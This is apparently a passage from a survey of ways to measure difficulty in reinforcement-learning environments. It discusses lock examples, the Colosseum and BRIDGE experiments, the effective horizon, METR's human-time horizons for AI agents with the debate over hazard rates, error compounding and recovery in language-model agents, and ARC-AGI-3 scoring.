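One could link policies that differ by a single change and look for a path along which the return never falls. In the ten-step lock that gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct pull before the first mistake, correcting the first wrong lever always raises the return, so at most ten changes lead to the goal. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, all 1,023 wrong sequences earn nothing, so their returns don't help choose which lever to change. However, the paths depend on how one writes the policies and which changes one allows. Hernández-Orallo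 points out that there are infinitely many search methods and that averaging over them would be infeasible.

A complete list of policies and their returns still leaves out the feedback an agent gets during an episode. Adding the potential-based rewards described earlier therefore doesn't change the response curve, the distribution of scores, PIC or POIC for the lock, although it makes the lock much easier to learn.

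## Experiments that compare hardness measures with learning algorithms

Learning agents use feedback that random sampling does not. To test whether a measure of difficulty applies to them, researchers calculate it for many environments, train agents in each one, and check whether the agents do worse where the measure is higher. These measures are usually called hardness measures, and most come from proofs about how much experience an algorithm needs. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) compares several measures from these proofs with the results of real agents.

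### Reaching states and estimating values

Conserva and Rauber separate two kinds of hardness. Visitation complexity is the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity is the difficulty of working out a good policy from the experience collected so far. The send-back version of the ten-step lock is hard only because of its visitation complexity. Reaching position ten takes some effort, but a single pull there shows which lever is correct. With two slot machines that pay out 50% and 51% of the time, the only difficulty is estimation. An agent can play either machine at any moment, but it needs about 19,000 plays of each to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

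The diameter, the longest average trip between two states, measures only visitation complexity, because it ignores rewards. For estimation complexity, one candidate is the environmental value norm:

*C* = max over *s*, *a* of √Var[*V*\*(*s*′)]

Here *V*\*(*s*′) is the best expected return from the next state, *s*′. The next state may depend on chance. If an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and to a state worth 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 5, and an agent needs about 97 tries to estimate the average to within 1. If both states are worth 10, the standard deviation is 0, even if the agent can't predict which one comes next. The norm is the largest such standard deviation in the environment.

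Another candidate uses the gap between the best action in a state and each of the others:

Δ(*s*, *a*) = *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards. The measure adds up 1/Δ for every action that isn't the best. A gap of 0.1 adds 10 and a gap of 0.01 adds 100, because small differences take more experience to detect.

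Neither measure ranks the three locks correctly. The value norm is 0 for all of them because nothing in them is random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum of reciprocal gaps is about 168 for the stay-put lock, 67 for the send-back lock and 17 for the trap lock, which reverses their real order of difficulty. A mistake that loses more reward creates a wider gap, and wider gaps lower the sum on the assumption that such mistakes are easier to notice. But an agent in the trap lock notices its mistake too late to undo it.

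Conserva and Rauber object that small gaps also make it easier to find a nearly optimal policy, because a wrong choice then loses little reward. They add that almost every measure based on values ignores randomness in the rewards. Such measures treat a lever that always gives a reward of 0.5 the same as one that gives 0 or 1 at random, although an agent has to pull the second lever many more times to learn its average reward. They would like a measure that always ranks two environments in the same order as the regret of a near-optimal agent, or the amount of experience it needs. Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues moved towards this by weighting each gap by how hard it is to reach the state where it occurs, but their measure applies only to episodes of fixed length, and there is no efficient way to calculate it.

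### The Colosseum experiments

Conserva and Rauber built Colosseum, a software package with eight families of small environments in which a designer can change one property at a time. Most are grid worlds, but DeepSea resembles the trap lock. Its agent goes down a pyramid one level per step, and one wrong turn puts the large reward out of reach until the agent restarts at the top.

In one set of experiments, they changed an environment step by step and recorded the regret of an agent tuned for each version. These are the trends for an empty room that the agent crosses by stepping forward and turning:

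| Change | Diameter | Value norm | Sum of reciprocal gaps | Regret of the tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More actions replaced by random ones | rises steeply | falls | rises | rises, but less than the diameter |
| More actions ignored | rises steeply | falls | rises | rises, but less than the diameter |
| More states | rises steadily | rises slowly | rises steadily | rises faster than the measures |

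Random replacements make it harder for the agent to reach a chosen state, but they also make its choices matter less, so the values are easier to estimate. The diameter reflects only the first effect, and the value norm reflects only the second. The diameter also rises when the environment slows down. If nine out of ten pulls had no effect on the stay-put lock, its diameter would rise from 9 to 90, although the agent would have the same number of levers to learn.

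The trends varied between families. In DeepSea, for example, the tuned agent's regret hardly changed as random actions became more frequent.

For a second set of experiments, Conserva and Rauber chose 20 environments for each of four settings, with a wide spread of diameters and value norms. The agents were tabular, which means that they keep a separate record for every state and action. Q-learning updates a table of Q-values, UCRL2 is the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, and PSRL is a form of Thompson sampling. The table gives their average regret over 500,000 steps, on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst):

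| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | not tested |
| Episodes, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | not tested |
| No episodes, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| No episodes, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

UCRL2's regret was higher in environments with a larger diameter and a larger value norm. For the other two agents, the value norm seemed to matter more. But each run allowed only ten minutes of computing time for learning, and in environments without episodes, PSRL often ran out of time before step 10,000. It then repeated a poor policy for the remaining 490,000 steps, so its regret there partly measures how slowly it computes.

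Colosseum makes an environment ergodic, in the strict sense that every policy eventually reaches every state, by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. In the non-episodic setting, Q-learning did far worse in these environments than in the communicating ones. Conserva and Rauber explain that a random replacement can introduce a serious error into Q-learning's estimates, which then takes many samples to correct. The ergodic and communicating settings contain different environments, so the random actions may not account for the whole difference. Still, an environment can be difficult for a particular learner even if the agent can recover from any mistake.

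Conserva and Rauber also tested agents that use neural networks instead of tables, giving each state a vector of numbers such as the agent's coordinates. The best was DQN, which trains a network to estimate Q-values. With episodes, its average regret was 0.19 in the communicating environments and 0.15 in the ergodic ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 for an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and an estimate of its value together. In the ergodic environments without episodes, DQN's regret depended more on the diameter, while the other agents' regret depended more on the value norm. Conserva and Rauber suggest that an agent that can't cope with estimation will do badly even when the states are easy to reach. If so, no single ranking of environments can be right both for agents that cope with estimation and for agents that don't.

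### How far ahead a learner has to look

Popular deep learning algorithms explore mostly by acting at random. This takes exponentially long in the worst case, yet the algorithms often learn quickly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found a likely reason. In many environments, the action that does best when all later actions are random is also the one an expert would choose. For example, a chess beginner who plays thousands of random games from a position may notice that losing the queen usually leads to defeat, even without knowing how to use the queen to win.

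They turned this idea into a simple algorithm called GORP, for deterministic environments. At each step of the episode, GORP does the following:

1. It tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions and acts at random for the rest of the episode. It does this *m* times for each sequence.
2. It averages the total reward that followed each sequence.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and goes on to the next step.

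With *A* actions and *T* steps per episode, this takes *T*²*A*^*k* × *m* steps in total. Since *m* equals *A*^(log_*A* *m*), one can write the total as *T*²*A*^*H*, where

*H* = min over *k* of (*k* + log_*A* *m*_k)

and *m*_k is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. *H* is the effective horizon. It is low if the agent needs to plan only a few steps ahead and random play reveals the rest.

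In the trap lock with ten-step episodes and a reward only at the goal, GORP with *k* = 9 tries all 512 combinations of the first nine levers. After the right combination, the tenth pull reaches the goal half the time by chance. One repetition (*m* = 1) is enough, so *H* is about 9 + log₂ 1 = 9, almost the length of the episode, and the search takes 100 × 2^9 = 51,200 steps. If each correct pull before the first mistake earns 0.1, GORP needs only *k* = 1 and *m* = 1, because a pull earns a reward exactly when it is correct. *H* is then 1, and the search takes 200 steps.

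The result is the same if the environment gives all the 0.1 rewards together at the end of the episode, because GORP compares only total rewards. The sparse lock was hard because nine correct pulls followed by a mistake received no more reward than an immediate mistake.

For the same reason, the effective horizon misses the benefit of the potential-based rewards described earlier. In the lock, a mistake cancels them, so the totals that GORP compares stay in the same order and *H* is still about 9. GORP would have to look at the rewards one by one to benefit. (If the designer lets the agent keep the potential when time runs out, the rewards no longer cancel, and *H* can change.)

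### The BRIDGE dataset

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments, to test the effective horizon on familiar benchmarks. It contains shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 grid worlds. For each environment, they used a program to list every state, sometimes tens of millions, and the result of every action. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

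In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally just by choosing the action with the best average result under random play. PPO solved 77% of these and only 29% of the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated how many steps different theories predict that an algorithm will need, and compared the predictions with the steps PPO and DQN really took. The rank correlations were:

| Prediction based on | PPO | DQN |
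|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Time for a random agent to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| States × actions × steps per episode | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Worst case for the number of actions and steps | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Steps GORP needed in practice | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The measure in the fourth row is close to a static complexity measure, since it only multiplies sizes together, and it poorly predicts which environments take longer to learn. Its typical prediction was still closer to the true number of steps than the effective horizon's, off by a factor of 20 for PPO compared with 31.

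The effective horizon's predictions are also far from exact. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that the effective horizon, *H*, is at most 10.2. With three actions, that gives an upper limit of about 184 million training steps, compared with a worst-case figure of about 10^25. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The correlations for each algorithm cover only the environments it solved, so PPO's leave out 60 of the 155. For all 155, Laidlaw and colleagues used the effective horizon to predict whether an algorithm would succeed. With the best cutoff, these predictions were correct 86% of the time for both algorithms. Always predicting success would have been correct 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the improvement for DQN is modest.

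### Environments with randomness

GORP builds a fixed list of actions, which is little use if the same action can have different results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the BRIDGE environments so that each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 environments. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict the return from what the agent sees, so it can act sensibly in states it has never visited. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO.

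The definition also had to change. The stochastic effective horizon is

*H* = min over *k* of [*k* + log_*A*(1/Δ_k²)]

where Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state, when the agent looks *k* steps ahead and assumes random play after that. Rewards are scaled so that no episode earns more than 1. For the sparse lock, the minimum is at *k* = 10, where the gap is 1 and *H* is 10. For the lock that pays 0.1 per correct pull, the smallest gap is 0.1, so *H* is 1 + log₂ 100 ≈ 7.6, much higher than the 1 that GORP needs. The formula allows for noise in the returns that the lock doesn't have.

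Laidlaw and colleagues compared how many steps pairs of algorithms took in the environments that both solved. The rank correlation between step counts was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and only 0.48 for PPO and DQN. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed. These results support the idea that deep learning algorithms succeed largely in environments where random play is informative, but PPO solved 27 more environments than SQIRL, so it must also have some other advantage.

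### The same environment as an image and as a list of numbers

All these measures describe the states and what the actions do, but not how the states look to the agent. The states' appearance made a large difference to the two networks that Yuan and Xie trained on a ten-state lock. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) studied this effect in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, using a new package, Pharos, that can show an agent the same environment as either an image or a vector (a short list of numbers).

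The experiments used four classes of environment. Simple grids and frozen lakes, which are grids with holes to avoid, have fewer than 100 states. The versions of Freeway and Breakout have millions. Tabular Q-learning did better than DQN in the small environments and worse in the large ones, and it failed to solve Breakout in the time allowed. It learns about each state separately, so filling a table with millions of entries takes much longer than filling one with 100.

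Whether DQN performed better with vector or image observations depended on the environment. On an 8-by-8 frozen lake, its return was 0.96 with vectors and 0.00 with images. In one version of Breakout, it was 20.7 with vectors and 35.0 with images. Conserva and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that neural networks handle a short list of coordinates well but have more trouble with the long list needed to describe every brick.

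They also tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the reciprocal gaps and the effective horizon, using linear models. The quality of a model is given by R², the share of the variation in regret that it accounts for:

| Model fitted to | R² |
|---|---|
| All environments and observations | 0.09 |
| Images only | 0.3 |
| Vectors only | 0.6 |
| Frozen lake | 0.96 |
| Breakout | 0.92 |
| Freeway | 0.67 |
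| Simple grid | 0.42 |

The low figure for the first model is partly due to its form. The model included the type of observation only as a fixed amount added to the regret in every environment, so it could not represent an effect that is harmful in a grid and helpful in Breakout. The high figure for the frozen lake is also less impressive than it looks, because the model has five adjustable numbers and the results list only six frozen lakes, each with two types of observation.

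The comparison between images and vectors is the more convincing result because the environment stays the same. For Freeway, the type of observation was the only statistically significant predictor. Conserva and colleagues conclude that the form of the observations often matters more than the traditional measures of hardness. They worked mainly with DQN but repeated the experiments with PPO, whose performance correlated with DQN's at 0.81.

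### Measures that need a complete map

Calculating the diameter, the value norm, the gaps or the effective horizon normally requires a full table of states, actions and results. With a million states and ten actions, the best general method that Conserva and Rauber give for the diameter takes on the order of 10^22 operations. The value norm and the gaps take about 10^15 with a discount factor of 0.99. Deterministic environments need less computation because each action has only one result, but the size of the table can still be a problem. Conserva and colleagues estimate that just keeping track of 100 million states takes more than 30 gigabytes of memory.

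Anyone who has calculated the gaps already knows the best action in every state. A designer can still use them to build a benchmark with a known range of difficulty, but they can't be used to estimate the difficulty of an environment that nobody has solved, which was the original reason for wanting a measure.

Other measures, such as policy information capacity and its variant POIC, require only the ability to act in the environment. These two summarize the returns of random policies, but Nkhumise and colleagues point out that neither accounts for how hard it is to explore the states. They suggest, among other improvements, measuring how far random policies are from the best one, which requires the tester to know the best policy.

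A tester can also estimate hardness by running GORP or SQIRL and counting the steps it needs to solve the environment. In BRIDGE, GORP's count predicted PPO's results almost as well as the effective horizon calculated from the full table. However, Laidlaw and colleagues still used the table to calculate the best possible return, which they compared with SQIRL's return to decide whether it had solved an environment. They also searched for the best settings of *k* and *m* in each environment, so the total number of steps was larger than the count for the successful run. If the simple algorithm fails, as SQIRL did in 86 of the 155 environments, the tester learns only that the environment is harder than some limit.

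### The limits of a correlation

A correlation from a small benchmark can be very imprecise. If environments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for PPO's correlation of 0.81, across the 95 environments it solved, would be roughly 0.73 to 0.87. For the correlation of 0.807 across the 13 tasks of Furuta and colleagues, it would be roughly 0.46 to 0.94. Both intervals should probably be wider, because many environments in a benchmark are variations on the same few games.

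Even a precise correlation between a hardness measure and an agent's regret may come from a factor that affects both. In the Colosseum experiments, adding states raised three hardness measures (the diameter, the value norm and the sum of reciprocal gaps) as well as the agent's regret. In a benchmark where the environments differ mainly in size, all three measures would therefore seem to predict difficulty, as would the number of states.

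A stricter test of these measures is to change one thing at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues added shaping rewards to their grid worlds in 77 ways and used the measures to predict how much faster or slower the algorithms would learn. The effective horizon's predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, well below the figures for the whole dataset. The measure of how far ahead rewards matter did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. For a designer who wants to know whether a new reward will help, these figures are a better guide than the 0.81 from the whole dataset.

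None of these benchmarks tests what happens when a mistake is permanent. The environments either reset after each episode or let the agent get from any state to any other. Colosseum includes a family of environments where the agent can't close a door once it has opened it, but none of the 80 benchmark environments come from that family. A measure could therefore predict all the results above and still be useless for an agent that can't start over after a mistake.

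Designers of environments for language-model agents rarely have a table of states. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such environments, reports that many designers describe difficulty by counting interaction steps, tools, calls to other programs or lines of code, while others calibrate it with the results of strong models or people. AI GameStore, for instance, uses expert ratings and median human performance for its games. Results from models and people measure difficulty more directly than these static complexity counts, but they depend on who is tested.

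## Observations of current AI agents on long interactive tasks

Testers now often grade tasks for language-model agents by how long a skilled person takes to do them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this scale in 2025. Testers can use it without a table of states, and can grade a task that no agent has solved as long as a person has. Because companies have already trained the agents, testers can choose the tasks but not what the agents learned beforehand.

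### Human time as a difficulty scale

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed while checking the task. Each agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

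*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 1/2 when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every task near its horizon. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

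A task counts as long only if its parts depend on each other. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take humans, is therefore meant for tasks in which earlier actions affect later ones, although human time alone doesn't show how large that effect is.

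### Where the scale runs out

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has trouble measuring them. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the model solved so many tasks that the remaining failures give little evidence of where its limit is.

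How long people take is also least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. But it saw the model misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success.

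*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that some work is hard for agents for reasons other than its length.

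### Objections to the scale, and METR's answers

In a March note, METR (2026) found that the curve it fits to estimate time horizons is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks changes the estimates even more, often by a factor of two in either direction, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

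Critics also object that a 50% chance of success is too low for most useful work. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. This is consistent with the 299 successes in a row needed to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could pass more than 98% of them, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

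The sharpest dispute is over whether METR's time-horizon scale applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the leading model in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

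Those 26.7 hours come from converting scores on another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, into horizons, not from METR's measurements, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolation than against METR's data. METR also makes a narrower claim than many of its readers do. It describes its tasks as self-contained and much cleaner than most paid work, and compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A factor of 33 is consistent with that, but it also means a horizon measured on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on another.

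In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The fall in success with task length invites a simple explanation, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed soon after METR published its first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

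*p*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one day, meaning that it completes half of one-day tasks, would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The predicted success rate is the same whether the work is described as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. Ord took a good fit of this model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary steps and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

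By eye, the constant-rate curve fits about as well as METR's, better for some models and worse for others, and it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, reports that 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons across models, so a constant rate tends to overstate how reliable agents are on shorter tasks.

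Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* for how the hazard changes:

*p*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the claim that a constant hazard rate describes the data in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

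The curves agree at the 50% horizon and separate quickly on either side of it. For a horizon of two hours, they give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |
| Constant hazard, *k* = 1 | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Falling hazard, *k* = 0.37 | 6 minutes | under 0.1 seconds | 31% |

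A tenth of a second is too short to do much work, so the last row shows that these curves mean little far from the data. Hamilton's fits didn't settle which curve is right either, because the Weibull fit better for seven of the 14 models and METR's curve fit better for the other seven. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

### Long tasks or hard tasks?

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The risk is constant within each task, but in the combined curve it appears to fall from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are from the easier half.

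Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with β no greater than 1 can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The same curve can also come from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works. The fall in success with task length is therefore not enough to determine whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

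Zhao's solution is to use repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds in one attempt with probability *e*^(−λ*t*) succeeds in both of two independent attempts with probability *e*^(−2λ*t*), which is also its chance of succeeding once on an equally hard task twice as long. If this holds for every task and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, it also holds for the averages, so the curve for two successes at any length matches the ordinary curve at twice that length. The factor is less than two if the hazard rises and more than two if it falls. In the Weibull model, it is 2^(1/*k*).

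For the leading models in METR's data, the median factor was about 1.3 in the older suite and 1.4 in the newer one. The GPT-5 example suggests that agents are more consistent than a constant hazard allows. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, it succeeds in half of all attempts, but it succeeds twice in a row on the same task about 42% of the time, far more than the 25% expected if it had a 50% chance on every task.

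If human time measured progress through an otherwise similar problem, this would mean a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. But a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would produce the same numbers. The result also depends on which data are used. Zhao compared attempts from different batches to avoid treating attempts that shared a technical fault as independent. In the older suite, the 95% intervals for all five leading models indicated a factor below two, while in the newer suite the intervals for three of the five did. When the analysis included all attempts but only the tasks whose human times METR had measured, the intervals indicated a factor below two for none of the ten leading models in the newer suite.

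Zhao concludes that separating these explanations requires experiments that test the same task at several lengths. METR's data are not enough, because each task comes in only one length.

### Whether a model's own errors cause more errors

Length is easy to vary in laboratory tasks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing letters according to a rule. The share of perfect answers fell sharply beyond a certain length, rather than decaying exponentially as it would if every repetition carried the same independent risk of error. For these tasks at least, the risk of error per repetition rises as the task goes on, and differences between tasks can't explain the rise because the operation never changes.

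Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the cause. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. Each turn, the model received words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so it could fail only in carrying out the steps. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

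Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, either because a long record of earlier turns might be harder to read or because the model's earlier mistakes might be misleading it. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and compared accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next. Larger models were affected too, but models that reason at length before answering were affected much less.

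In the addition task, a mistake doesn't change the words still to come, so the environment behaves like the stay-put version of the ten-step lock. But the mistake makes the rest of the task harder, because the model reads its own past output along with the new words. For such an agent, the difficulty of the remaining steps depends on its past output as well as its position.

The tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones can't explain a model's first mistake. It also doesn't affect the success rate on tasks where a single mistake means failure. It matters when recovery is possible, because an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another while trying to recover.

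Both studies used tasks that a short program could do without error, and many current agents can write and run such a program. The experiments show how models behave when they must carry out every step themselves, but the task is much easier for an agent that can use a program.

### Noticing a mistake and undoing it

Newer models seem better at changing course when an action fails. METR's 2025 paper compared 31 randomly chosen failures by GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. But 16 of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, compared with eight of GPT-4's. o1's failures may have come from harder tasks, so these counts don't compare how well the two models recover on the same problem. They do show that an agent can repeat failed actions less often and still fail to notice that its work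 is unfinished.

Interactive tasks are easier when the environment stops automatically once the agent reaches the goal, because the agent doesn't have to recognize success. Hartmann and Koller (2024) point out in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* that some environments do this, but most require the agent to announce that it has finished. METR's paper reports that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback, where failure is also harder to recognize.

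An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes gains little from a chance to restart. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds half the time and the agent may restart once. If it recognizes every failure, it succeeds 75% of the time. If it recognizes 60% of its failures, it succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. If it recognizes none, it succeeds 50% of the time, as all three agents would without a restart.

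Current tasks differ widely in how much an agent can undo. Hartmann and Koller distinguish tasks in which the agent only gathers information to answer a question from those in which it changes the state of the world. An agent that looks up facts in Wikipedia can follow a useless search with a better one, and only its final answer is permanent. In AppWorld, where an agent operates a set of everyday apps, an action can make a change that the agent then has to fix, if it can. Software tasks often fall in between. An agent can rewrite a faulty function, but it can't restore a deleted file without a copy.

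The time a task takes a human doesn't indicate whether an agent can undo its mistakes. A careful engineer might need two hours to move a database whether or not a backup exists, but an agent that makes one bad deletion can recover only with the backup. Comparing scores on Wikipedia questions with scores on app tasks doesn't isolate the effect of being able to undo mistakes, since the tasks also differ in their tools, observations and goals. A cleaner test would be to give the same agent one task in two versions, with and without an undo command, and report how often it used the command and how often it succeeded.

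### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a colored grid, was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. The same month, Cotra reported a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Task length on METR's scale cannot explain both results, since models that could do half a day's programming failed at games that people solved easily.

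The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. At launch, an agent's score for completing a level was the number of actions a strong first-time human player needed divided by the number the agent took, capped at 1 and then squared. An agent that took twice as many actions as the person therefore scored 25%, and one that took ten times as many scored 1%. A player can restart a level, so most mistakes aren't permanent, but careless exploration lowers the score. The rule favors agents that learn from a few well-chosen actions over those that try everything.

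The same score can reflect quite different kinds of difficulty. If levels count equally, an agent could score 70% by completing every level with about 20% more actions than the person, or by matching the person on 70% of levels and never completing the rest.

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so which model looks better depends on which Astra score one uses.

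Changing only the setup can move a model's score by 30 points, even when the games and the human players' results stay the same. The setup determines how the model sees the screen, what it can store between actions and which tools it has, so a score measures the model and setup together. METR's horizons also depend on both. For each model, METR uses a small group of practice tasks to choose among several sets of tools and instructions, and it also checks whether the model had enough computing budget. This makes the test fairer to each model, but part of the growth in horizons may come from better tools. When METR moved to its current suite, it changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. Its new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old confidence intervals, although those intervals are wide.

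### Skill or memory

A high-scoring agent may also have seen the solution before rather than worked it out. In the trap version of the ten-step lock, an agent that must discover the correct levers almost never reaches the goal, while one that saw the list of them during training reaches it every time. A tester who watched only the second agent couldn't tell how hard the lock is to solve by exploring. The tester could check whether that agent had relied on the list by changing the correct levers, after which it would do no better than the first.

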